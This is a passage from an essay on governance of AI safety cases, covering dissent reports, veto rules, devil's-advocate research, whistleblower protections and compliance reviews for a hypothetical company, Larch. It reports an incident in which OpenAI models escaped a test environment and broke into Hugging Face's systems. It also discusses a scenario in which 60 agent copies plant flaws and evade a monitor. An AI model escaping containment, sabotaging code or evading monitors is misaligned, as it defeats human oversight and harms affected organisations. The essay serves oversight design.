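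| | OpenAI's guidelines | Anthropic's pilot | Clymer and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues against the case | Someone outside the training team | An internal stress-testing team | People commissioned by the regulator |
| What they can see | The safety case, and whatever else the company lets them see | Evidence beyond the published report | Whatever the regulator can obtain |
| Who answers | The training team | The report's authors | The developer |
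| Who decides | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Nobody, because the models were already in use | The regulator |

### Why someone should have to reply

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

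Those employees spoke up without being assigned to, and later events suggest that they had good reason, but nobody was required to answer them. If the same warning had appeared in a dissent report under the September guidelines, the training team would have had to respond. The team might still have said that the tests had to move quickly, but a senior reviewer who read both the warning and the response could have seen that the concern about monitoring had not been addressed.

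It is less clear how much of this procedure OpenAI now follows. In September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice, 卜 reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

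OpenAI has reviews between stages and people to oversee them, but this does not show that anyone writes a dissent report for these reviews or that one senior reviewer can block a model.

According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident to the public, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree about publishing it.

### What a veto changes

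A group that can only give advice is easier to ignore than one that can veto a decision. For example, under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

Suppose three senior reviewers each have a 50% chance of recognising that a training run is too dangerous and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, the outcome depends heavily on the voting rule.

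| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 88% | 27% |
| Two of the three must object | 50% | 3% |
| All three must object | 13% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on the stakes. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, individual vetoes are better than a majority vote when a dangerous run would do more than about 64 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. A run that might lead to a catastrophe easily meets that condition. For a decision that Larch can reverse within a day, the added protection may not justify stopping a quarter of its safe projects.

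The three reviewers are unlikely to be independent. They read the same document and work for a company that wants the model, so they will tend to miss the same problems. If they always agreed, three vetoes would give no more protection than one.

A veto may also affect who gets the job, because managers could be reluctant to give that much power to their most sceptical safety expert and appoint someone more accommodating. In that case, a perceptive critic who can only advise might do more good than a veto-holder who never finds a problem. The board could address this by choosing the veto-holders itself and not letting the managers of the training run reject its choices.

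### Is assigned dissent as good as the real thing?

Someone who argues against a safety case only because it is their turn may not try very hard, and their colleagues may not take them seriously. Psychologists have studied this problem in devil's advocates, who are assigned to criticise a plan whether or not they disagree with it.

Having a devil's advocate seems to be better than having no assigned critic. *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (Schwenk, 1990), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they simply received an expert's recommendation. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which one side argues for a plan and the other for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. These findings support requiring a dissent report more strongly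 than they support staging a full debate between two sides.

Real disagreement seems to work even better than assigned disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and observed what information they asked for. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

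The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reached a similar result in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). A sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate they tested. Another of their studies that year, *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, suggests that a devil's advocate can backfire, because people responded by thinking of more arguments for their original view. In a company, managers might come away from a staged debate more confident than they should be.

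A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck et al., 2006) studied 135 groups of three that each chose between four job candidates. Each member had different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever succeeded. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when every member was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

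None of these experiments measured how many faults people found in a safety argument, and none of the participants had a product to sell, so the size of any benefit at an AI company is unknown. But the results are a reason for Larch to look for someone who already has doubts. Its board could ask eight qualified employees to read the safety case's summary and privately write down the chance that its conclusion is wrong. If seven write 5% and one writes 40%, the one who wrote 40% should write the dissent report. If nobody has serious doubts, Larch should appoint someone anyway and tell the decision-makers that the dissent was assigned.

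Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making*, found that groups using a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Larch should therefore avoid making the same person devil's advocate every time.

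### Fear of reprisal, and fear of leaks

A company can hardly find the employees who really doubt its safety case if they are afraid to identify themselves. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say they followed the company's norms as they understood them, and deny leaking to the press. They also ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

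The letter gives only their side, and it does not say that OpenAI dismissed them for criticising a safety case. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage such criticism, because an employee who does not know why the three people were dismissed may decide that it is safest to write a mild dissent report.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety incidents if they report, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. This would help someone in the position of the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring. It offers less protection to someone who only thinks the safety case has a weak step, because a weak argument is not itself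 a specific danger.

Larch can cover that gap in its own rules. A board member appoints the dissenter and reviews their performance in that role, so the head of engineering cannot punish an awkward report. The dissenter can interview engineers without telling managers who said what. Larch never judges the dissenter by whether the objections succeeded, which would discourage people from raising doubts they could not yet prove. OpenAI's guidelines reportedly apply the same idea to those making the case, by including the safety case in the performance review of the leader responsible for a training run.

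Companies also worry that an attacker could use a dissent report's list of weak points, or that a lawyer could quote it in court. Larch could reasonably put the exact trick for evading its monitor in an annex that only the decision-makers and the people fixing the monitor can read. But withholding the transcripts from the dissenter would be a mistake, because the dissenter would then have to write in generalities that the safety case's writers could easily dismiss.

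### When the arguing should stop

Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers stop once no credible doubt remains, but someone has to decide which doubts are credible. The safety case's author will be inclined to stop too early, and the person assigned to argue against it will be inclined to go on too long, so someone else should decide.

The burden of proof may matter more than the stopping rule. Critics who write a counter-case, like the one about Larch's 60 copies, have to show only that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Critics who write a risk case have the much harder task of showing that the system is too dangerous. Larch's reviewers had no evidence that the agent would ever plant a flaw, so they would probably have lost if they had been required to prove that it would. If the judges had then approved the agent, they would have shifted the burden of proof from the company to its critics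 without saying so. The rules of any hearing should state that the developer loses if neither side proves its point.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that decision-makers could hold to such a rule. He criticises proposals to make a developer halt until outside auditors accept its safety case. He thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the verdicts would rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to continue. Companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

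Westover's other main objection is that checking each deployment may come too late. A company could develop methods that are dangerous in the wrong hands, and someone could steal them before the company deploys anything. He would prefer blunt limits for now, such as a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

Another problem, which Westover considers smaller, is that a halt until every objection is resolved could last too long. A rival might build powerful AI first, and people would have to wait for AI's benefits.

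These are strong reasons not to rely on hearings as the only brake on AI development, but weaker reasons against assigned dissent inside a company, which would otherwise make the same decisions with less criticism. They also apply less to a case like Larch's, where the board has set a limit on the risk and can reverse its decision within a day. The two sides then have something definite to disagree about. With the most capable models, the decision-makers may find the safety case and the dissent report equally plausible, in which case the result will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

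### Checking promises separately

Some disputes can be settled without a debate. If Larch commits in its safety framework to running a new test on every version of the agent, someone can check whether those tests exist. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines reviews in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its framework. These reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also cost money, create security risks and can damage the company's reputation, though the paper suggests that practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

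It poses six questions about how to run a review, and suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach to each. As an illustration, Larch might choose between these:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One consultant | An audit firm with a technical specialist | A joint team with expertise in every risk the framework covers |
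| What information do they use? | Larch's documents | Documents and interviews | Documents, interviews, server logs and test records |
| How do they assess compliance? | Tick off each promise | Check the evidence for a sample of promises | Check every promise, and whether Larch served its purpose |
| What does Larch disclose? | That the review took place | A summary of the findings | The full report, with a reason for each cut |
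| How do the findings affect decisions? | The head of engineering reads them | The board must respond | A serious breach suspends the agent |
| When does the review happen? | Once a year | Also before each new version | Also on dates Larch does not know in advance |

Larch does not need to choose the same level throughout. A small team that can read the logs and suspend the agent would be more useful to Larch than a large one that reports to the head of engineering and sees only documents.

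A compliance reviewer should not also be the dissenter. Larch could keep every promise in its framework and still let 60 copies of the agent plant flaws on the same morning, and a reviewer checking whether Larch kept its promises would have no reason to notice. The compliance findings are still useful to the dissenter. If Larch skipped a promised test, the dissenter should ask which claim that test would have supported.

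### A timetable for one decision

Larch's safety case expires on May 31. Suppose the head of engineering wants to keep the agent running until August 31 and switch on its memory. Larch starts work on the decision at the beginning of May, with a new safety case already written.

| Working day | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of engineering | States the decision and gives everyone a description of the system |
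| 1 | A board member who did not write the case | Appoints the dissenter and two outside reviewers, and arranges their access to transcripts, logs and staff |
| 2–3 | Dissenter and reviewers, separately | List hazards from the description alone |
| 4–9 | Dissenter | Reads the case, interviews engineers, tries to get flaws past the monitor and writes the dissent report |
| 4–9 | Outside reviewers | Read the case and check its evidence |
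| 10–13 | The case's three authors | Answer every objection in writing |
| 14 | Dissenter | States which answers are good enough, and what evidence would settle the rest |
| 15 | Everyone above | Attend a two-hour hearing, chaired by the board member, at which the reviewers question both sides |
| 16–17 | Outside reviewers | Rank the open objections and recommend a decision |
| 18 | Head of engineering and head of security | Write down their decisions and reasons separately, then compare them. Either can refuse |
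| 19–20 | Board | Considers any request to override a refusal, and tells staff the result |

The dissenter, reviewers and authors would spend about 47 working days in total on this process, a little over half what the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took. It adds no delay if Larch starts on time, because the agent can keep running under the old safety case.

After day 9, the dissenter can add an objection only if it arises from the authors' answers or new evidence, or if it could change the decision. The last exception applies even on day 20, because refusing to hear a serious objection would leave the danger in place. The outside reviewers judge whether an objection qualifies.

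If Larch runs out of time, it switches the agent off on May 31. This will put pressure on everyone as the date approaches. Larch can relieve some of that pressure by preparing a more limited option, such as running the agent for one more month with its memory still off, but that option also needs a valid safety case.

When the two heads approve the agent over the dissenter's objections, the dissent report stays attached to the safety case. The dissenter and the authors each add a forecast, such as how many flawed changes an audit will find by August 31. Larch compares both forecasts with the result and passes the comparison to whoever writes the next dissent report.
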